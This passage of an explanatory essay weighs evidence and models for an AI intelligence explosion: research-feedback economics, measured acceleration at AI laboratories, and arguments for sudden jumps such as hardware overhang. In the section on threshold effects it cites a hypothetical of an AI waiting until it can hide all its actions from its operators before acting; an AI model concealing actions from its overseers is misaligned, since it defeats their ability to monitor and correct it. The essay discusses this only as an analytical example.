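With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the effort. A software-only explosion would then need ideas to become easier to find as AI improves, and in that case human researchers could have started an explosion without help from AI. With an elasticity of exactly 1, an explosion is possible but needs a higher r (above 2 in this example). An r above 1 is enough only when the elasticity is above 1.

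Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From these two changes they got an elasticity of 2.58, which suggested that computing power and staff were strong substitutes.

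Whitfill and Wu next assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. These models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even as computing power became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

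The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither is very secure. The study has no direct figures for research computing, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, every year. Another estimate for the same company and year has about 90 per cent of research and development computing going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio never changed, but if it did change, the second version could be badly wrong, because it treats the number of frontier-sized experiments as constant over a decade. In the first version, a different way of calculating computing prices reduces the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

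Better software might not relieve the shortage. Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also improve the largest training runs, so a laboratory that keeps using all its chips to build the biggest model it can will be able to run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. It could run more if it built a smaller model than its chips allow. It could also learn more from small experiments. If results from models a thousandth of the size reliably predict what happens at full size, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Researchers already make some predictions of this kind, and an AI that kept getting better at them could keep easing the shortage.

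### Training time

Frontier training runs today can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, by the third doubling, about eight months after full automation, software efficiency would be doubling in 2.6 months. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks. A laboratory can't keep up with that pace if it has to train a new model from scratch to benefit from each improvement.

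More efficient training helps, but a laboratory has to divide the gain between speed and capability. If a training run takes three months and efficiency rises fourfold, the laboratory can train an equally capable model in a quarter of the time or use the full three months to train a better one. It can also do some of each, with a smaller gain in both.

The more promising reply is that many improvements don't require training a new model, because developers can repeatedly improve an existing one through further training and better tools. Nobody knows how far this can go, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would hold back progress. Ord showed that even a fixed minimum training time would rule out only growth to infinity.

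### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad uses several of these obstacles to argue against what he calls the singularity hypothesis. This is the claim that AI systems will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, causing a break in human history. (Such a break doesn't require AI progress to jump above its trend.) Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that arguments like Chalmers's don't provide it. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, resources and physics impose limits, and exponentially more computing power has tended to bring only steady gains in performance.

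Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair, because Chalmers's proportionality thesis has to hold through round after round of improvement, and a few years of fast progress can't establish that. But the demand is a weaker objection to more modest claims. Davidson and Houlden's scenario of three years of progress in one year would be dramatic, though it doesn't require acceleration to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

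The claim that ideas get harder to find is well supported, but by itself it only shows that b is above zero. To show that the loop dies out, Thorstad would need b to be larger than a, and the estimates of r slightly favor a being larger.

Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which AI can improve only one part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can make only one of them more efficient. If that process becomes ten times as efficient, training needs 55% as much computing power as before. Even if it became infinitely efficient, training would still need 50%, so overall efficiency can never more than double. AI progress would speed up and then slow down again. The objection fails if AI can later improve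 the other process too. How likely that is depends on the kind of work, and research judgement may be among the hardest parts to automate.

The argument from steady gains is weaker than it appears, because it depends on the scale used to measure them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rises by a roughly constant number of points each time the computing power used for training doubles, so exponential inputs bring linear gains on this scale. But if each extra point makes AI research a certain percentage more productive, a linear rise in points produces exponential growth in research productivity. The size of that percentage therefore matters much more than the shape of the curve.

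### How far short is the loop today?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer and futurist Ramez Naam argues that the best current data imply the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, but argues that even the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that just maintaining that pace may require better AI. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

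Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, the research group behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The model multiplies three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the result is above 1.

1. **The return on research.** Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency triples every year, and that the inputs to research do too. Efficiency therefore doubles once for each doubling of research effort, which gives a return of 1. This resembles r, but the effort includes computing power as well as people.
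2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** The estimate is 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** From what companies report about their engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point has made AI research about 9 per cent more productive since coding agents appeared.

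The product is 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6. A doubling of efficiency therefore makes research about 50 per cent more productive, but research has to become twice as productive to keep up the pace. Each point would have to add about 15 per cent instead of 9 to close the gap. On these figures the loop needs to be 1.7 times as strong, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's.

His range follows from estimating the third number differently, using the share of research spending that pays for running AI systems. If laboratories spend their money efficiently, and a tenth of it goes on AI labour, then 10 per cent more AI labour should raise total research effort by about 1 per cent. Older data on language model performance suggest that one extra point on the index is worth as much as 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the model. With a spending share of 10 per cent, the strength of the loop is between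 0.1 and 0.2, so it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Other combinations of inputs would give the same range, but only if today's AI contributes much less to research than engineers report, or the return on research is much lower.

The result in this version depends mostly on the spending share, and laboratories publish almost nothing about it. The share may also be changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the spending share is what makes the loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, a few years of automation could close much of the gap.

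The first number is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast software efficiency is growing. The table shows the effect of replacing only that figure.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return on research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 | 0.6 |
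| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | All of training | 2.1 | 1.2 |

If the highest estimate is right, the loop would already be sustaining itself. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The figures are too rough to treat either "1.7 times" or "5 to 10 times" as a measurement.

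### What full automation would change

Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that the loop isn't yet strong enough. They disagree with him mainly about what will happen as AI takes over more of the research. Today, a better model helps with only part of the work, and people do the rest. If AI did all of it, the loop's strength would be r, which is probably above 1 on Chan and colleagues' figures.

The AI workforce would also start out very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that language models produce) a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher per working day, that would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an AI researcher as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than current models. If that assumption holds, the initial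 boost to progress could be very large even with r below 1.

The spending-share method gives a less certain answer for a fully automated laboratory. If the whole research budget paid for AI labour, the strength of the loop would rise to between 1 and 2, close to the range that Chan and colleagues use for r. But experiments would still cost money. If they took half the budget, the strength would be between 0.5 and 1, and the loop would fall just short of sustaining itself. Much of Naam's disagreement with Chan and colleagues is therefore about whether researchers can replace experiments, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two versions conflict.

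The evidence on both sides also comes from a small group of people. Whitfill helped produce the estimates of r, the study of computing power and the model behind Naam's chart, and Eth and Davidson are among those who cite the estimates of r as support. Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams using separate data would be.

### Disagreements about data and about the model

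Laboratories could settle some of the dispute by publishing figures they already have. These include how much computing power each training run used, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how many technical advances come from AI. Researchers could then estimate the return on research and the spending share more precisely, which would narrow most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.6.

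Data could also help settle whether experiments are a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either one, the two would be complements. A better but more expensive test would be to give teams random amounts of each.

Other disagreements are about the model itself, so more figures of the same kind wouldn't resolve them. Chan and colleagues count a more capable AI as a larger number of researchers, but a crowd of mediocre researchers may never match a single brilliant one. If so, gains in capability could strengthen the loop more than their calculation allows. The models also keep r constant while the workforce grows enormously, the assumption Trammell and Thorstad have most reason to reject. Economists have tested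 these equations on industries that grew by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would require the equations to hold at rates many times higher.

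## Is AI progress already speeding up?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. Most individual benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) can't track this over several years, because models soon solve nearly all the problems in them. Researchers therefore rely mainly on two broader measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

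### The two yardsticks

METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes on half its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 14 hours. But Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about an hour.

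Time horizons have been doubling faster and faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated it at 4 to 4.5 months. However, an acceleration like this can happen without a feedback loop. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing the computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They can't keep increasing it so quickly once it takes up a large share of their budgets.

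METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. Todd used other scores to estimate a time horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, but the longest task in METR's collection took 30 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure in public models. No one knows how long a time horizon would have to be before AI could replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite time horizon would correspond to that point.

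The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into one score. It estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch sees scores rising faster since early 2024. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes internal tests. Todd's best guess is that the AECI gives more weight to coding and to long tasks that involve using tools, while mathematics has more influence at the top end of Epoch's version.

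### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models.

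Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade, so the estimate may not apply to more open-ended work.

The main public evidence is the AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and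 METR found that most of them fitted about equally well.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because the earlier figures for Anthropic are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

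METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life". Most of the effect so far therefore comes from AI helping people with their research.

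Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Accepting the 80 per cent figure therefore means trusting METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic and controlled its own conclusions. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

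The redactions matter for forecasts too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important to the dispute over computing power and training time, but the analysis behind it is not public.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published figures on AI's part in their research, but they measure different things.

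Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it does not measure how fast the work goes. A laboratory could have AI lead a quarter of its research and gain very little speed if people still do the slowest part or experiments have to wait for chips.

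In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) finish the research tasks they are given without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the completion rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Success varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages don't describe research as a whole. The variation also makes it harder to describe automation with one number, since a laboratory might automate monitoring completely and still depend on people to write the code.

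Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), from the news site Decrypt, reports that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

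However, in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace, so AI could be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. The pace may also have changed since the report. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure that would settle the question.

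### Why code and surveys overstate progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how large the true gain might be.

Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then makes researchers 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as productive. Overall progress speeds up by less, because research also needs computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by a factor of 2^0.55. If he is right, eight times as much code speeds up overall progress by a factor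 of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8.

This still assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. In a METR experiment from early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per completed change when they were allowed to use AI, although the estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code were padded to the same degree, the eightfold rise would shrink to a 4.4-fold one. People also use AI for work they would never have bothered to code by hand, such as redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Even so, Kwa thinks coding agents have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

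Surveys have a different weakness, which is that people are poor judges of their own speed. The programmers in the 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Speed can also rise more than the value of the work. In a later survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times, but an increase in value of only 1.4 to 2 times.

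Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about 4 times from Mythos Preview, and about 12 times from the most capable internal model in October. The October figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the figure of 4 is very unlikely if it means that AI is worth as much as having everyone work four times as fast at everything. Todd reports that Greenblatt's own estimate was about 1.6.

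The October figure may be less absurd than it sounds, though. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate. Some AI progress comes from larger training runs, so if these grow no faster than before, software must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about 10 because the remaining ideas are harder to find after several months at the higher pace.

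With Greenblatt's exponent, a speed-up of 3.5 times would double overall progress. Anthropic suggested in April 2026 that doubling would take about ten times the speed-up it was then observing, which means a speed-up of roughly 40 times. A poll result of 12 times could mean that overall progress has far more than doubled, or that it hasn't come close. Until researchers agree on how to convert these speed-ups into overall progress, even a perfectly accurate staff survey would be weak evidence of the pace of AI progress.

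### The step at Mythos

Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on the AECI than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. On the previous trend, that gain would have taken about six months. When Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores, the size of the speedup depended heavily on where the second line began. With the break at Opus 4.5, the growth rate rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, because the second line then depended almost entirely on Mythos.

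Even if this step was real, it was small. Six months of progress in two months puts Mythos four months ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial only if it is at least ten years ahead.

One possible explanation is that Mythos was trained with an unusual amount of computing power. Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. An exceptionally large training run brings future progress forward, but a company can't do one every few months. METR is confident that training computing power did not start growing faster, which counts against this explanation. But dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that Mythos could have been on the long-run trend for computing power while the smaller models released around it were below it. In that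 case, part of the step would come from comparing models of different sizes.

The step is poor evidence for a feedback loop. Anthropic said at the time that human research explained the gains it could identify, and that the people involved had no significant help from AI.

Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the trend before or after it. The unreleased models in METR's data make this explanation difficult to defend. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, because scores kept climbing faster than the old trend after Mythos.

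There may still have been a jump. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump adds to the total once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to it. As dprkay acknowledges, the error bars are large enough that the apparent change of slope could partly be noise.

### No runaway yet, and a much earlier forecast

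Naam argues that the data don't show a runaway acceleration. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale to compare them with those of OpenAI's and Google's models, and Mythos appeared to be roughly on the existing trend. This fits Todd's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up with the other companies, as does METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. But the conversion used Anthropic's own data, so it isn't independent evidence, and it came before the unreleased models that changed METR's estimate.

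The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, drew a very different conclusion from METR's assessment. It calculated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 per cent chance of reaching this point before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will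 be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They used several methods, which give the following dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
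| Extend staff's reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods draw on the same few months of data from Anthropic. The last one assumes that the 1.7 estimate is correct, although METR called its 80 per cent figure a guess. The forecast moves later if the model also has to match an effect of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

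A further problem is that METR's benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, which don't include choosing a promising experiment. That choice takes "research taste", which is close to research judgement. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". If judgement improves more slowly than benchmark scores, a straight line through those scores could give too early a date.

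Mowshowitz had expected a substantial acceleration before METR confirmed it. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift that date dramatically.

### A step, a faster trend or a loop?

The evidence best fits a faster continuous trend, perhaps with a modest step at Mythos, at least for Anthropic. A single step with no lasting change fits worst because it can't explain the unreleased models. The acceleration is smaller for the industry as a whole, and DeepMind's October report suggests that some laboratories may have had none.

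AI is probably responsible for part of the faster trend, but that doesn't make the loop self-sustaining. If each gain in AI led to further gains half as large, the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or 2. A loop at half the strength it needs to sustain itself would therefore eventually double the pace of progress. At Naam's estimated strength of 0.1 to 0.2, the pace would rise by 11 to 25 per cent. If METR is right about AI's share, either the loop is stronger than Naam believes or coding agents have given researchers a one-off boost that will fade as ideas get harder to find.

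A self-sustaining loop would make the slope of the index keep rising, even if the computing power used for training grew no faster than before. dprkay suspects that this has begun, with progress at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about twice the old rate more recently. A year of noisy scores from one company is too little to confirm it. The evidence would be stronger if several more models scored above Anthropic's new trend of about 29 points a year and other developers' scores showed a similar upward bend.

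## Could AI jump without a feedback loop?

A feedback loop makes progress accelerate, but a jump above the trend needs some other cause. Researchers have mainly proposed four, none of which requires AI to improve itself: the discovery of a missing insight, a small design change like those that separated people from apes, a stock of unused computing power, and secrecy.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts began to collect such arguments because the debate had changed so few minds. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) found none of them very compelling, but suspected that her collection was missing something, since many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her. AI Impacts built a catalogue from the collection and also found no convincing reason to expect a large jump around the arrival of AGI, but treats the question as open.

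### A missing insight

Today's AI systems might be missing just one idea that would make them general. If intelligence is simple enough, researchers could find that idea in one step, and the gain would be enormous because intelligence is so valuable. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence might be simple. For example, it evolved fairly quickly, and the thinking needed to play Go might be most of what many other intellectual tasks require.

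The main reply is that people have invented many simple things, and very few of them caused a jump. Another is that deep learning, the method behind current AI, may already be the missing idea. Further progress would then come from more chips and many refinements, which tend to arrive gradually.

Paul Christiano adds that a single project often leaps forward when it adopts a trick it had been missing, but the best system in a field rarely does, because its developers have already used the easy tricks. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, as a possible counterexample. Christiano replied that it had helped significantly, but not hugely compared with the gains from continuing to enlarge models.

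A small gain in ability can still cause a large jump in usefulness. Suppose a project has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An AI system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes 0.5 per cent of such projects, while one that does so 99 per cent of the time finishes 61 per cent. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has reason to wait if it can hide only 95 per cent of its actions from its operators, but reason to act if it can hide them all. Someone who watched only the results would see a sudden jump, even though the underlying skill rose smoothly.

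The insight argument could therefore be right, but there is little evidence for it. Threshold effects are more plausible, though they explain sudden success at particular tasks rather than a sudden arrival of general intelligence.

### From apes to people

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, yet people have landed on the Moon while chimpanzees make simple tools. If such modest changes to the brain led to such a large gain in ability, modest changes to an AI system might do the same.

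Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the most detailed version of this argument. He uses the evolution of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, to ask whether a mind becomes much harder to improve as it gets better. He offers several reasons to think that it doesn't:

1. **Time.** By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to modern humans. If improvements had been getting exponentially harder, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.
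2. **Brain size.** Better thinking needed a brain four times as large, not a hundred times. Yudkowsky believes that most of the improvement came from better "algorithms", meaning the way the brain processes information.
3. **Energy.** The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection should shrink the brain and save the energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth its cost.
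4. **Rivals.** If early gains were cheap and later ones expensive, other species should have nearly caught up while hominids were making the expensive ones. Many species have evolved poison and none is far ahead of the rest, but humans are far ahead of every other living species in intelligence.

One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over time, which would hide the growing difficulty. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the spread takes 875 generations, or about 17,500 years if a generation lasts 20 years. With an advantage a hundred times smaller,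 the chance is 0.06 per cent and the spread takes about 1.75 million years. Mutations with tiny benefits hardly ever spread, so each of those that built the human brain must have raised fitness considerably.

Yudkowsky accepts that this argument has some weaknesses. If hominids preferred even slightly cleverer mates, a small gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in fitness. Brain size is also a poor measure of thinking. The point about rivals seems weaker still, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans and were close competitors until they died out. Only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard intelligence was to evolve, so the fact that it evolved on Earth may make the process look easier than it is.

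Even if every step is right, this doesn't amount to a jump. Yudkowsky reads the fossils as showing that hominid thinking improved at a steady or moderately accelerating rate, while what hominids could do with it changed suddenly. In 2021 he argued that the sudden change in ability is what matters for AI. Evolution selected brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that there must be designs for which a small change brings ability in many fields at once, and that an AI developer could come across one.

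### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. In the passage that Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's success has little to do with the abilities that give people their huge advantage, so it would be unsurprising if simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at science or at building up a culture. Selection didn't favor those changes until hominids lived in a way that rewarded them, and then many of them evolved in a short time.

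*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales rise from almost nothing to millions, and the company seems to have become far more capable overnight. A company that cared about profit from the start would not have had such a jump. AI developers care whether their systems are useful, so they should make the easy improvements early.

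AI Impacts points out that if evolution had been selecting for human-like success, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. This reply therefore predicts that AI developers will build weak general systems before strong ones.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had shown only that AI *could* follow a different path from evolution. He argued that humans prove a widely general design exists, and that nothing guarantees a weaker design will be useful for years before a widely general one arrives. When he wrote this in 2021, he called the generality of GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI the year before, "weirdly shallow".

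The evidence since then supports Christiano's view. Early language models were general but weak, and companies used them while each generation became more capable. METR's time horizons have risen from seconds to many hours over a long series of models, with no gap like the one between apes and people.

Christiano's reply depends on developers selecting for the right abilities. In a discussion of Ngo's post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, one contributor questions whether they will. AI is easiest to train and test on tasks that a computer can grade. If research judgement depends on something such tasks don't reward, a simple way to improve it could go unnoticed for years, much as a simple change that would have helped chimpanzees accumulate culture may never have been selected for. A jump is therefore more plausible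 in abilities that nobody measures well than in coding or mathematics.

### Brains or culture?

Chimpanzees pass on little of what they learn, but people share their knowledge with others. AI Impacts doubts that individual intelligence explains most of human success, because groups that share innovations through language can achieve far more than any one member.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each generation makes 100 discoveries and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If the share is 50 per cent, the stock of knowledge settles at 200 discoveries. At 90 per cent it settles at 1,000, and at 99 per cent at 10,000. If nothing is lost, it grows without limit. Individuals are equally clever in every case and differ only in how well they teach.

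Yudkowsky considers this objection at length and compares it to dividing up the return on an investment portfolio. If more of humanity's success comes from language and larger populations, less can come from better brains. And if people have already crossed the threshold at which knowledge starts to build up, AI can't gain from crossing it again.

He answers that people may be only just over that threshold. They can describe a skill but can't copy it into someone else's head, whereas AI systems could duplicate themselves by the thousand and share whatever they learn. He adds that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did, although it came much later. But he grants that going from no sharing to a little could matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing.

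*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains why the human jump may not carry over to AI. Genes changed slightly from one generation to the next, while each brain started from scratch and learned much faster over a lifetime, but almost all of that learning was lost at death. Once people could build on what earlier people had learned, a huge amount of learning that would have been lost suddenly began to accumulate, so progress had to speed up sharply. AI training, by contrast, changes the model itself, and language models learn from human writing from the start, so they already have much of the benefit of culture.

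Together, the replies from selection and culture leave the evolutionary argument as only weak evidence for a jump. Yudkowsky's narrower conclusion, that minds don't become exponentially harder to improve on the way to human level, is still plausible, but it supports fast progress as much as sudden progress. Something like the cultural jump could also happen if AI systems that now forget what they learn on the job began to keep and share it, though they would start with far more shared knowledge than early humans had.

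### Unused computing power

Computing power might accumulate before anyone knows how to use it well. If the right algorithm then appeared, its developers could run it on a vast number of chips at once, without waiting for new factories. Researchers call this unused potential a hardware overhang. AI Impacts also lists the related argument that a company that has just trained the first AGI could run a great many copies on the same chips, because training an AI system takes much more computing power than running one.

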